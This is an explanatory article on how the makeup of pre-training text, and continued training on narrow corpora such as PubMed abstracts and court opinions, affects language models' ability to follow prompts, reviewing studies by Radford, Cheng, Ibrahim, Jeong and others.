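# Narrow pre-training corpora, data diversity and instruction following in language models

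## How a model trained on plain text comes to follow prompts

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is, and it can write by choosing continuations one after another. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns from an enormous body of documents that people wrote for other people, such as news, manuals, novels, forum threads and scientific papers. Although hardly anyone wrote those documents to teach a machine to carry out requests, a model with no other training can often translate, summarise or answer a question if given a suitable prompt. This ability depends on what the documents contain, which matters in practice to anyone who trains a model on narrow text, such as medical abstracts or court opinions, because that model may have learned the facts of its field and still answer prompts badly.

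### The training loss

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then treats the probability of a whole document as a product, one factor per token, each factor depending on everything before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and that sum is the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

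Each term is the loss on one token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and a token it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. After every batch of text, an optimiser shifts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the total. The formula treats questions and answers like any other text. The model predicts each token once and uses it as context for all the tokens after it.

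That double role allows a model to learn tasks from plain text. Suppose a web page asks for the capital of Peru and the next word is "Lima". A model that uses the question to predict that word has a lower loss than one that doesn't, so training on the page makes the model better at answering questions, although nobody labelled the page as an exercise. An exam paper, where one question follows another, instead trains the model to follow a question with another question.

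### Prompting, in-context learning and instruction tuning

Prompting means getting a model to do a task through its input alone, with no change to its weights. The usual vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples, and a few-shot prompt includes several. The paper's experiments typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token input. In-context learning means picking up the task from those examples. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

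Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in the prompt or recognises a task that appeared in pre-training. If the model mostly recognises tasks, the contents of the training text limit what any prompt can achieve.

Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that uses instructions paired with good responses. A model that has not been through it is called a base model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets. They also suggested that base models may do worse without examples because prompts are harder when they do not resemble the format of the pre-training data. Their experiments did not test this directly, but the explanation for why models trained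 on narrow corpora follow prompts poorly relies on much the same idea.

### The argument of the GPT-2 paper

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which presented GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gave an early explanation of how plain text could teach a model tasks. Its argument starts from ordinary supervised learning, where a system for one task estimates p(output | input). A system for many tasks must also take the task into account, so it estimates p(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written as one string, such as "translate to french" followed by an English text and then a French one. A model that predicts the whole string must also predict the French part. The supervised loss is therefore the language-modelling loss counted only over the output tokens, and a model that reached the lowest possible value of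 the full loss would also reach the lowest possible value of the supervised loss.

No real training run reaches the minimum of the loss, and Radford and colleagues reported that in preliminary experiments learning from plain text was much slower than learning with explicit supervision. A second limit, which matters more for narrow corpora, is that the argument covers only strings that occur in the training text. If a corpus contains no translations, the loss has no term for translating.

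To train GPT-2, OpenAI looked for text with as many natural demonstrations of tasks as possible. The team collected about 8 million documents from links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". The team had filtered out non-English pages, but some French remained inside English ones. In one article, a man complains about the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Another quotes a politician's French post, followed by "which translates as" and the English. The phrases "in French:" and "which translates as" function as instructions to translate, although no one wrote them as lessons.

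A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in GPT-2's training data, some 500 times less than researchers then commonly used for unsupervised translation. GPT-2 could still translate a little, scoring 11.5 BLEU from French into English and 5 from English into French. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, out of 100. The best unsupervised system of the day scored 33.5 from French into English. GPT-2 also had a limited ability to summarize. Putting "TL;DR:" after an article, as web users do before a short version, raised its score by 6.4 points over no cue, but it still barely beat three sentences picked at random.

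These results show that demonstrations and abilities occur together, but not that one produced the other. Testing that requires removing the demonstrations from the training text. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) first counted them in the training text of PaLM, a Google model, and found over 30 million translated sentence pairs in only 0.34% of the training passages. Most of the pairs followed no fixed pattern, and the team counted only a few thousand that came after a short cue such as "French:" or "Français:". Even so, when a zero-shot prompt named the target language in that language instead of in English, PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the difference vanished. Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models without the passages that held translations. In zero-shot translation from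 well-resourced languages into English, a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, while one with 8 billion fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner removal experiment in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They removed every document that mixed two languages, about 2% of the corpus, and trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch. Average translation quality dropped from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents that contained a text and its translation raised it to 20.2. Restoring documents that merely switched between languages, which were about five times as common, raised it to 12.4. Scores on cross-lingual understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%.

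This is good evidence that a model can learn a task from a small amount of the right text. It is weaker evidence about layout, because a model also learns which words correspond from a page paired with its translation, and Shao and colleagues trace most of the damage to losing those correspondences. Their prompts also contained five worked examples, so the model hardly needed to have seen how people ask for a translation.

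Text that helps a model learn to follow prompts may not look like a request. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of text. Removing these from the training data cut in-context learning accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for removing text at random. Medical writing has plenty of passages in which each sentence gives a drug and its dose, and these would presumably count as parallel structures.

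### One fact in three layouts

Long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, can lower a patient's vitamin B12. The invented snippets below present this fact in three kinds of document, each with a cue and the text a model would have to predict after it.

| Layout | Text that comes first | Text the model must then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Journal abstract | "Patients who took metformin for four years had lower serum" | "vitamin B12 than patients on placebo." |
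| Forum exchange | "Been on metformin for years and I'm always tired. Could it be my B12?", then a new username and a date | "Could well be. Metformin lowers it in some people, so ask for a blood test." |
| FAQ entry | "Can metformin lower my vitamin B12?", set as a heading | "Yes. Long-term use can reduce how much B12 the body absorbs." |

The model can learn the fact from the abstract. Once its weights link metformin to vitamin B12, "Vitamin B12" becomes easy to predict, and a prompt that reads like the first half of a researcher's sentence should elicit it. A patient's question is a different cue, and the model doesn't practice responding to it by training on the abstract. In the FAQ entry, the first token after the question is "Yes", which the model can predict reliably only by using the content of the question. An FAQ page also contains many such pairs, so the later ones resemble a few-shot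 prompt. In the forum, the next post may be a joke, a mistake or another question, but people there phrase their requests in far more ways than an FAQ editor would, and they include details that a good reply has to use.

Abstracts do contain tasks, though. Many journals print the word "Conclusions" before an abstract's last lines, and the text after it summarizes what came earlier. The same input-output pattern repeats across millions of documents.

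Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. They invented 100,000 people, wrote a six-sentence biography for each, and prepared six questions per person. They then trained a small model on all the biographies together with questions and answers about half the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, whose biographies were its only source of information about them. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), the next paper in the series, reports that a model trained on the biographies first instead, and on the questions only in later fine-tuning, got 9.7%.

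In the remaining condition, the model was pre-trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled order, and again saw no questions until fine-tuning. Accuracy rose above 96.6%. Plain statements were therefore enough to make the facts retrievable without question-and-answer text in pre-training, provided they came in several versions and some training on questions followed. These figures do not measure how a base model would respond to a question before any such training.

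### Three claims in one explanation

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, suggest that text from a single domain lacks diversity, which limits the variety of input-output patterns a model can learn from it. This is plausible, but it combines claims that need different evidence.

First, narrow text must actually contain few input-output patterns. One can check this by counting the patterns in the documents, without training a model. It need not be true of every narrow corpus. A collection made up entirely of medical FAQ pages would be very narrow, yet it would consist almost entirely of input-output patterns.

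The causal claim is that training on such text makes a model learn fewer of these patterns, or keep fewer if it already had them. Learning and keeping need separate tests, because a model trained from scratch on abstracts never had the patterns, whereas a general model trained further on abstracts did. Both effects could have other explanations. The narrow corpus may be too small, any sharp change of text may disturb a trained model regardless of what the new text contains, or the model may still have the ability but the prompts may fail to elicit it.

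The broadest claim is that variety matters more than corpus size. GPT-2 cannot settle this, because Radford and colleagues set out to make their dataset "as large and diverse" as they could, and so changed both at once. A proper test varies diversity and the number of tokens one at a time, holding the other fixed. Narrow corpora also tend to be small in practice, so casual comparisons are nearly worthless for separating the two effects.

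### Four kinds of diversity

"Diverse" can mean at least four things. Texts can vary in subject, such as cardiology and contract law, and in source, such as PubMed, Reddit or a newspaper archive. They can also vary in format, which is how a text is laid out, and in task, which is what one part of a text requires of the next part. Format and task are easy to confuse. An FAQ page and a forum thread differ in format but can involve the same task, answering a medical question, while one forum can contain requests to translate, to explain and to find a bug.

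The topic and format of web pages are largely independent. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled the pages in a 200-billion-token web corpus by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. The overlap between the two labels was about 0.10 on a scale where 0 means independence. They also grouped the pages with a standard automatic method that clusters documents by numerical summaries of their content, and the clusters matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). Sampling evenly across such clusters to diversify a corpus therefore mostly varies topic. Both topic and format seem worth adjusting. Changing the mix of topics raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average over nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 53.7, changing the mix of formats raised it to 53.4, and changing both raised it to 54.6.

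Few experiments vary only format, but Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come close in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote exam questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open-ended, keeping the content the same. Before fine-tuning, GLM4-9B got all four versions right for 12.08% of the questions. Fine-tuning on all four formats raised that to 19.61%, while extra training on multiple choice alone mostly improved multiple choice. These results support the importance of format, but they don't show that pre-training works the same way as fine-tuning.

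At a finer level, data can also vary in wording, as it did when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote their biographies. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats wording separately from subject and concludes that "different axes influence different outcomes". It tentatively recommends securing broad topic coverage first, then adding variety of wording if zero-shot performance needs it.

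Replacing a general web corpus with PubMed abstracts narrows subject, source, format and task at once. If the model then responds less well to prompts, we cannot tell which of the four changes was responsible. Comparing a model trained on abstracts with one trained on patient forums would at least keep the broad subject constant. Comparing it with one trained on the same abstracts rewritten as questions and answers would come closer to isolating the effects of format and task.

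## What happens when a general model is trained further on one domain

An organisation that wants a medical or legal model seldom trains one from scratch. It is cheaper to continue pre-training a general model on text from the field, in the hope that the model learns the field's knowledge and keeps its existing skills. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, the model seemed to learn the facts but often became worse at answering prompts. This result led them to the explanation that text from one domain offers too few input-output patterns.

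### LLaMA on abstracts, stock news and court opinions

The team started from LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy on PubMed abstracts (5.4 billion tokens), one on a year of news about more than 7,000 stocks (1.2 billion), and one on American court opinions (16.7 billion). Each run took 10,000 steps of 32 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 0.66 billion tokens in total. No run covered its full corpus even once, so repeated passes over a small dataset cannot explain the results.

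Cheng and colleagues then tested the models in three ways. For prompting, they wrote each task in several wordings and drew one at random for every question. Some tasks came with 4 to 20 worked examples and others with none. For fine-tuning, they trained the model for one pass on the task's training set before testing it. The third test probed the models' knowledge without asking questions. For medicine, they took exam items, removed those phrased as questions or instructions, and checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability as a continuation. For law, they gave the model a contract clause followed by "The topic is". They had no suitable dataset for finance.

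| Domain | Prompting, before and after | Fine-tuning, before and after | Knowledge probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 → 41.7 | 64.2 → 66.5 | 36.5 → 36.9 |
| Finance | 58.6 → 57.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | not tested |
| Law | 34.2 → 35.0 | 42.0 → 45.4 | 45.0 → 45.6 |

Scores after fine-tuning rose in all three domains, whereas one would expect them to fall if training on abstracts had simply made the model worse at medicine. Cheng and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had gained knowledge and lost prompting ability. To link that loss to narrow text, they cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by Longpre and colleagues and the work of Wei and colleagues on instruction tuning. These citations make the explanation plausible but do not confirm it, because Longpre's team trained models from scratch, Wei's trained on instructions, and neither tested further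 training of a general model on one domain.

### What the averages hide

Some individual tasks support the inference better than the averages do. On these tasks, training on raw text lowered the score when the model was only prompted, but raised it when the model was first fine-tuned on the task. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, the biomedical model's score fell from 59.6 to 52.6 with prompting but rose from 75.4 to 76.2 with fine-tuning. On a task that sorts Supreme Court opinions by issue, the score fell from 28.3 to 25.0 with prompting and rose from 31.7 to 36.7 with fine-tuning. A test of sentiment in financial text shows the same pattern.

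The evidence that further training adds knowledge is weaker. After fine-tuning, the biomedical model gained a total of 11.7 points across five tasks, but 10.2 of them came from judging whether two patients' questions have the same meaning, which may require little medical knowledge. In law, the whole gain came from the Supreme Court task. The probe scores rose by only 0.4 and 0.6 points, and the tables have no error bars.

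A shortage of question-answer pairs also doesn't easily explain the law results, because the average prompting score rose. By the team's count, court opinions contain far fewer such pairs than abstracts or stock news, so law should have suffered most if this shortage were the main cause. The average combines a lower Supreme Court score with a higher score for spotting unfair terms of service, which rose from 65.8 to 72.0. GPT-J-6B, another general model, showed the same split after training on legal text, but its average fell from 35.9 to 35.0. The choice of tasks therefore partly determines whether legal text appears to help or harm.

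The drops in the 7B models are small, and in finance most of the drop comes from the sentiment task. LLaMA-13B dropped more on biomedicine, from 48.6 to 44.7. But the team had limited computing power and trained it on sequences of only 512 tokens, so it differed from the 7B models in more than size.

Cheng and colleagues also ran general benchmarks without worked examples, and the results varied widely. After training on raw biomedical text, the model became slightly better at writing a sentence from a list of words (from 14.2 to 16.1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, its score fell from 55.7 to 42.6. The largest change was on QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. Its F1 score there fell from 34.0 to 3.0, while accuracy rose from 56.0 to 62.7.

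The formula for F1 explains how both can happen:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the share of pairs that the model correctly labels as duplicates and FP + FN is the share it gets wrong, or one minus the accuracy. Solving for TP gives about 11% of all pairs before the training and 0.6% after. The model had almost stopped answering "yes", and its accuracy improved because most pairs are not duplicates. This looks more like a new preference for one answer than a general loss of ability to respond to prompts. The F1 score barely changed after training on financial text, at 33.1, but fell to 15.3 after training on legal text.

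### Turning documents into exercises

If raw text lacks input-output patterns, adding some should help. Cheng and colleagues do this by using the phrases that often show how sentences in ordinary prose relate. A program searches each document for these phrases with regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. When "Therefore" joins two sentences, the program records that the first entails the second. It takes "However" to mark a contradiction, "due to" a cause and "is defined as" a definition. It uses the document's title as a summary. It also finds sentences with more than three specialist words and creates tasks in which the model must write a sentence using those words.

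The program then fits what it finds into a template, such as "What is the reason for" followed by the sentence that states the effect. Every template has several wordings. Some exercises are also reversed, so the model may have to write either a title for an article or an article for a title. The exercises come after their source document and a line such as "Answer questions based on the article". To keep one kind from dominating, the program takes at most two examples of each subtype per document, and finds about two exercises per document on average. Neither human annotators nor another language model has to write anything for individual documents.

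*Adapting Large Language Models via Reading Comprehension*, a set of slides by Cheng, Huang and Wei, gives an example of the method that uses an abstract about cancer of the vocal cords. The abstract reports that more of the patients are young and continues with "Therefore, an investigation was done". The program turns this into a question about whether the first statement entails the second, with the answer "Yes". That answer is logically wrong, because a rise in young patients doesn't entail that anyone investigated it. The exercise can still teach the model to answer questions in this format, but it teaches inference poorly.

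Since a few dozen patterns cannot cover everything people ask for, the team also mixed in general instructions from public collections, trying three ratios in each domain and keeping the best. They compared five kinds of training data:

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Raw text with mined exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
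| General instructions alone | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Raw text with mined exercises, and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The mined exercises improved on raw text in every domain, but in biomedicine they only brought the model back to its original performance. In finance and law, general instructions helped more than the exercises, even though they contained no text from the domain corpus. Much of the benefit on these tests therefore seems to come from practice at following instructions, whatever the subject. Combining the exercises with general instructions worked best in every domain, which suggests that the domain text helps once the model can use it.

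The row for raw text and general instructions is harder to interpret. In biomedicine and finance, the instructions more than offset the damage. In law, the score was slightly below that of raw text alone and 3.1 points below general instructions alone. A shortage of instructions in the legal corpus can't easily explain this, because the mixture supplied them.

The ablation is also limited as a test of cause. Training on instructions generally helps a base model answer prompts, even if the model was never damaged, so an improvement after adding instructions doesn't prove that their absence caused the original drop.

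In one of two smaller experiments that bear more directly on the role of variety, Cheng and colleagues left out one type of exercise at a time. Performance on general benchmarks of the omitted type fell for summarization, writing from keywords, inference and commonsense reasoning, but not for paraphrase detection. They suggest this is because the paraphrase exercises required the model to write a sentence, while the benchmarks required a judgement. That mismatch would also fit the QQP result, where the exercises brought the biomedical model's F1 score back only to 10.7. These results suggest that a model benefits from practising the kind of response a test requires.

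In the other experiment, they kept only one connecting word or phrase for each kind of exercise, and the average score fell from 44.1 to 42.7. They take the drop as evidence that diversity helps. But the program also found fewer exercises per document, 1.4 instead of 2.1, so the experiment reduced both the variety and the number of exercises.

The method worked on other models too. In biomedicine, the full mixture raised the average score of a 70-million-parameter model from 29.5 to 33.2, and that of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, which had already learned to follow instructions, from 46.2 to 50.9. In finance, the 7B model scored 63.4, slightly above the 62.5 of BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch on financial and general text.

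Khasanova, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *DACIP-RC*, later applied the approach to transcripts of business conversations and reported better zero-shot performance on tasks such as summarizing meetings and listing action items. They wrote 41 prompts by hand and used them to generate more than 25 million training examples. However, *DACIP-RC* leaves to future work which subsets of the data matter, so it cannot separate the benefit of varied tasks from the benefit of many examples.

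### Learning rate and replay

The main rival explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose some of what they learned when they train on something new. How much they lose depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step, and partly on replay, the practice of mixing some old training data into the new.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English corpus. They then continued training it on either SlimPajama, another mixed English corpus with many of the same kinds of source, or German web pages. The loss on held-out text from the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 after SlimPajama and to 3.56 after German. The first rise happened without any obvious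 narrowing of the data, since SlimPajama covers web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

Replay reduced forgetting and only slightly worsened performance on the new data. The team kept the total number of tokens fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. Without replay, the German run ended with a loss of 3.56 on the Pile. The loss was 2.83 when 1% of the tokens came from the Pile and 2.33 when 25% did. With 25% replay, the loss on German rose only from 1.11 to 1.16. A model with 10 billion parameters forgot slightly less than the small one after training on SlimPajama, and replay helped it by about the same amount.

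Higher loss on old text does not necessarily mean worse answers. After further training on SlimPajama without replay, the small model's average on English benchmarks rose from 33.95 to 34.93. After training on German instead, it fell to 29.20, or to 32.48 with 25% replay. Forgetting may therefore harm a model's ability to answer prompts only when it is severe. Medical abstracts are at least in English, but it is unclear how large a shift they are for a model like LLaMA.

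Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a higher peak learning rate made models forget more and adapt better. A high learning rate is probably not what went wrong for LLaMA. Cheng's team used a peak of 0.00001, a third of the lowest rate Ibrahim's team tried, although rates for different models are only loosely comparable. The lack of replay is a more plausible cause, because the raw-text runs contained no general text. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still describes replay as widely used and often effective.

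The two explanations are hard to separate because both imply similar remedies. Cheng's team mixed in general instructions, which supply input-output patterns but also keep some general text in the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained on SlimPajama one domain at a time, and they advise using a mixture instead. Both explanations fit this result too, because each stage was narrow and lacked the data from earlier stages.

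A cleaner experiment would compare two mixes of medical abstracts and ordinary web pages with the same token count, one with passages that resemble requests and responses and one without. If both mixes preserved the model's prompting ability equally well, forgetting would be the better explanation. If only the mix with those passages did, the request-and-response patterns would matter. Cheng's ablation does not include this comparison.

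*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence on narrow data and learning rate. It trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on a public set of instructions. Restricting the data to one type of question at the normal learning rate raised the loss on a fixed sample of the full set by only 0.06, too little to count as damage by the study's threshold. To degrade the model through a change of domain, the study trained it on mathematics problems at eight times that rate. But these problems were still questions and answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on abstracts or court opinions.

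### Medical models and the models they came from

The study by Cheng's team used one training recipe, but many other groups have released medical versions of general models. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons on medical questions, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

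An extended version of the study, by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covered ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It added questions about real clinical notes and a comparison after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning comparison is the most useful part here, because it repeats Cheng's contrast on models that other people trained:

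| Test | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

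On medical knowledge, the medical models often did worse when prompted, but after fine-tuning they never did significantly worse and won more than half the time. The average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, fine-tuning mostly produced ties, perhaps because notes look quite different from the published articles that most of these models trained on.

BioMedGPT-LM-7B is the most extreme case. Its developers made it by training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat further on PubMed articles. With three examples in the prompt, it did worse than the original on 92.3% of the knowledge tests, but after fine-tuning it did better on 75% of them and worse on none. In some of the clinical-note tests, it refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. This may be partly because its developers gave few details on how to prompt it.

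BioMistral-7B also started from an instruction-tuned model and trained on PubMed articles, but it never did significantly worse than the original model on the prompted knowledge tests. With three examples in the prompt, it did better on 46.2% of them. Two models of similar size, both trained further on biomedical articles, therefore had opposite results, so the starting model, the training settings or the prompts must also matter.

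Training on conversations seems to help in some cases. The training data for Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B included medical questions and conversations. When tested on clinical notes with no examples in the prompt, they beat the original model on 87.5% and 75% of the tests respectively and lost on none, as the pattern explanation predicts. Jeong and colleagues warn, though, that the original was a base model and may not have been able to respond properly without examples. Given three examples, Med42-v1-70B still did well, but Clinical-Camel-70B lost on two of the three tests the researchers could run.

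These figures depend heavily on how carefully Jeong and colleagues chose prompts. They picked the best prompt for each model from up to 110 combinations of format and examples, and resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether a difference was larger than chance. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference as a win, the share of zero-shot wins on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Two of the best prompts for one test differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer". Cheng's team averaged over random wordings, which avoids deliberately favouring one model, but a change of a point or two in their averages could still reflect how well each model handled those particular wordings.

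The comparison is a limited test of narrow text. The ten models differ in their training data and settings, and the comparison did not control for the amount of general text in the mix. Many of the general models had probably already been trained on PubMed, so the medical versions may have had little new to learn.

### Whether current models lose their instruction following

Cheng's main experiments used a base model. Many people now start from an instruction-tuned model, which can also lose its ability to follow instructions when trained further on raw text. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that further pre-training caused this loss, and recommends against it. Training the base model on the new text first and then adding the instruction-following ability preserved both that ability and the domain knowledge.

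*ORDER* (2026), a benchmark built around a fictitious world, tested the effects of domain training on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ordinary training on every token lowered the model's score by 18.2 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, for example about length or format. Two other training methods lowered it by only 1.8 and 0.5 points. *ORDER* attributes the large drop to next-token training displacing the patterns of instruction format, which is close to Cheng's explanation. The results of the other two methods show that a model can learn a domain without losing its ability to follow instructions, but they do not establish what caused the large drop.

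In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on news articles with the ordinary next-token objective and then asked it questions about them. When they updated all the model's weights, its score for overlap with the correct answers collapsed from 34.71 to 0.2. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, the score rose to 37.19. Both versions trained on the same articles, so a shortage of input-output patterns in the text cannot by itself explain the collapse. Updating all the weights did not cause a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B, or in the Llama model when it trained on scientific papers. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the 0.2 may come from one unlucky run.

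Their method, which is similar to Cheng's exercises, turns the text into requests and responses, such as asking the model to fill in a missing phrase or list the relations in a sentence. Training on these beat ordinary next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons and prevented the collapse. But the format did not always help. With LoRA, training the Llama model to fill in a single missing word lowered its score on the news questions to 28.13, well below the result of training on the raw articles.

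Specialising models on a large scale seems to do less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with their versions for coding and mathematics. It counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was low to moderate, higher for mathematics, and lower in larger models. The researchers also read through the errors and found weaker instruction following. Without examples in the prompt, a coding model might answer a question about an American president and then carry on writing code. Adding examples reduced the problem. The paper did not quantify these effects, but the behaviour resembles what one would expect from a model recently trained on a lot of code.

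In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tracked eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, during further training on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. To preserve instruction following, they merged each trained model with its original by interpolating between the two sets of weights. Another language model then compared the merged model's answers to medical prompts with those of the original. Its ratings of the merged models reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With so few models, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

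Most of the early gains were in clarity, helpfulness and engagement, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training. A model could therefore sound like a medical expert before its answers became much more accurate. On a separate test that used scoring rules written by physicians, only two of the eight final models scored higher than their originals. Because Doll and colleagues report results for the merged models only, their study shows that a model can be trained on a domain and still respond well, but not how much training on German text weakened instruction following before the merge. Harmon and colleagues did not find merging to be a reliable fix for forgetting in the models they examined.

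## How often text contains something like an instruction

Cheng and colleagues checked whether text from a single field is short of input-output patterns by counting one kind, a question followed by a sentence, in their three domain corpora and in RedPajama, a public collection of general text.

### A count of questions and answers

Their program searched for this pattern:

{What|Who|When|Where|Why|Which|How}{SENT1}? {SENT2}

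A match starts with one of seven question words, runs to a question mark and includes the next sentence. The results are in tokens, so a long answer adds more than a short one. The third column below is each rate multiplied by 0.66 billion, the most tokens any of the 7B models trained on.

| Corpus | Matching tokens per million | Matching tokens in a full training run | Change in prompting score |
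|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.8 | about 500 | +0.8 |
| Biomedicine | 22.5 | about 15,000 | −2.5 |
| Finance | 236.8 | about 155,000 | −1.0 |
| General text (RedPajama) | 490.26 | – | – |

By this measure, general text has about 22 times as many questions and answers as medical abstracts and about 600 times as many as court opinions, but only twice as many as stock news. The 500 tokens in the legal run would amount to perhaps 20 short exchanges. Even in general text, the matches make up only 0.05% of tokens.

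The pattern is crude, as two invented passages show. The first could come from a clinic's website: "Can I drink alcohol while taking metformin? A small amount is usually fine. How should I take the tablets? Swallow them with a meal. Tell me what to do if I miss a dose. Take it when you remember, unless the next one is almost due." The passage contains three requests, each with a response, but the pattern matches only the one that begins with "How". It misses the first because "Can" is not on the list, and the third because the sentence beginning "Tell me" has no question mark.

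The second passage imitates a court opinion: "The question is whether the landlord gave proper notice. We hold that he did not. What more could the tenant have done? She had already written to him twice." The pattern matches the rhetorical question, which the next sentence doesn't really answer, and misses the question that the court decides. Judges may just phrase questions differently from the people who write FAQ pages, so a low count for law doesn't prove that court opinions rarely pose questions and answer them.

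The count also fits the tests poorly. The biomedical model lost seven points on PubMedQA, where the answer to each question is yes, no or maybe. Such questions usually begin with words like "Do" or "Is", which the pattern doesn't include.

Law has the fewest matches, yet its prompting score rose slightly. Biomedicine fell further than finance, as the explanation predicts, but three domains cannot establish a correlation, since chance alone would put them in the predicted order one time in six. The domains also differ in their tests and in much else about their text. Cheng and colleagues write only that the low rates "could lead to" the decrease.

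### Requests and responses on the web

Classifying whole pages gives a broader picture than searching for question marks. Wettig and colleagues labeled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, by format. They used a large Llama model to classify a sample, then trained a small model to reproduce its labels. The small model's labels matched the large model's on 91.8% of the pages where the large model was confident.

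| Format | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| FAQ | 0.4% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% |
| Personal blog | 22.9% |

FAQ pages and question-and-answer forums together make up 1.2% of the corpus, or 12,000 tokens per million. That is over 24 times the rate that the search pattern found in RedPajama. The two corpora differ, and a forum page contains more than questions and answers, but the gap suggests that the pattern misses most questions and answers. The share of instruction-like text on the web also depends heavily on what one counts. Including tutorials and customer support raises it to 5.6%, and also including comment sections and discussion forums raises it to 13.9%. Each page gets only one label, so a blog post that ends with a list of reader questions counts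 only as a blog post.

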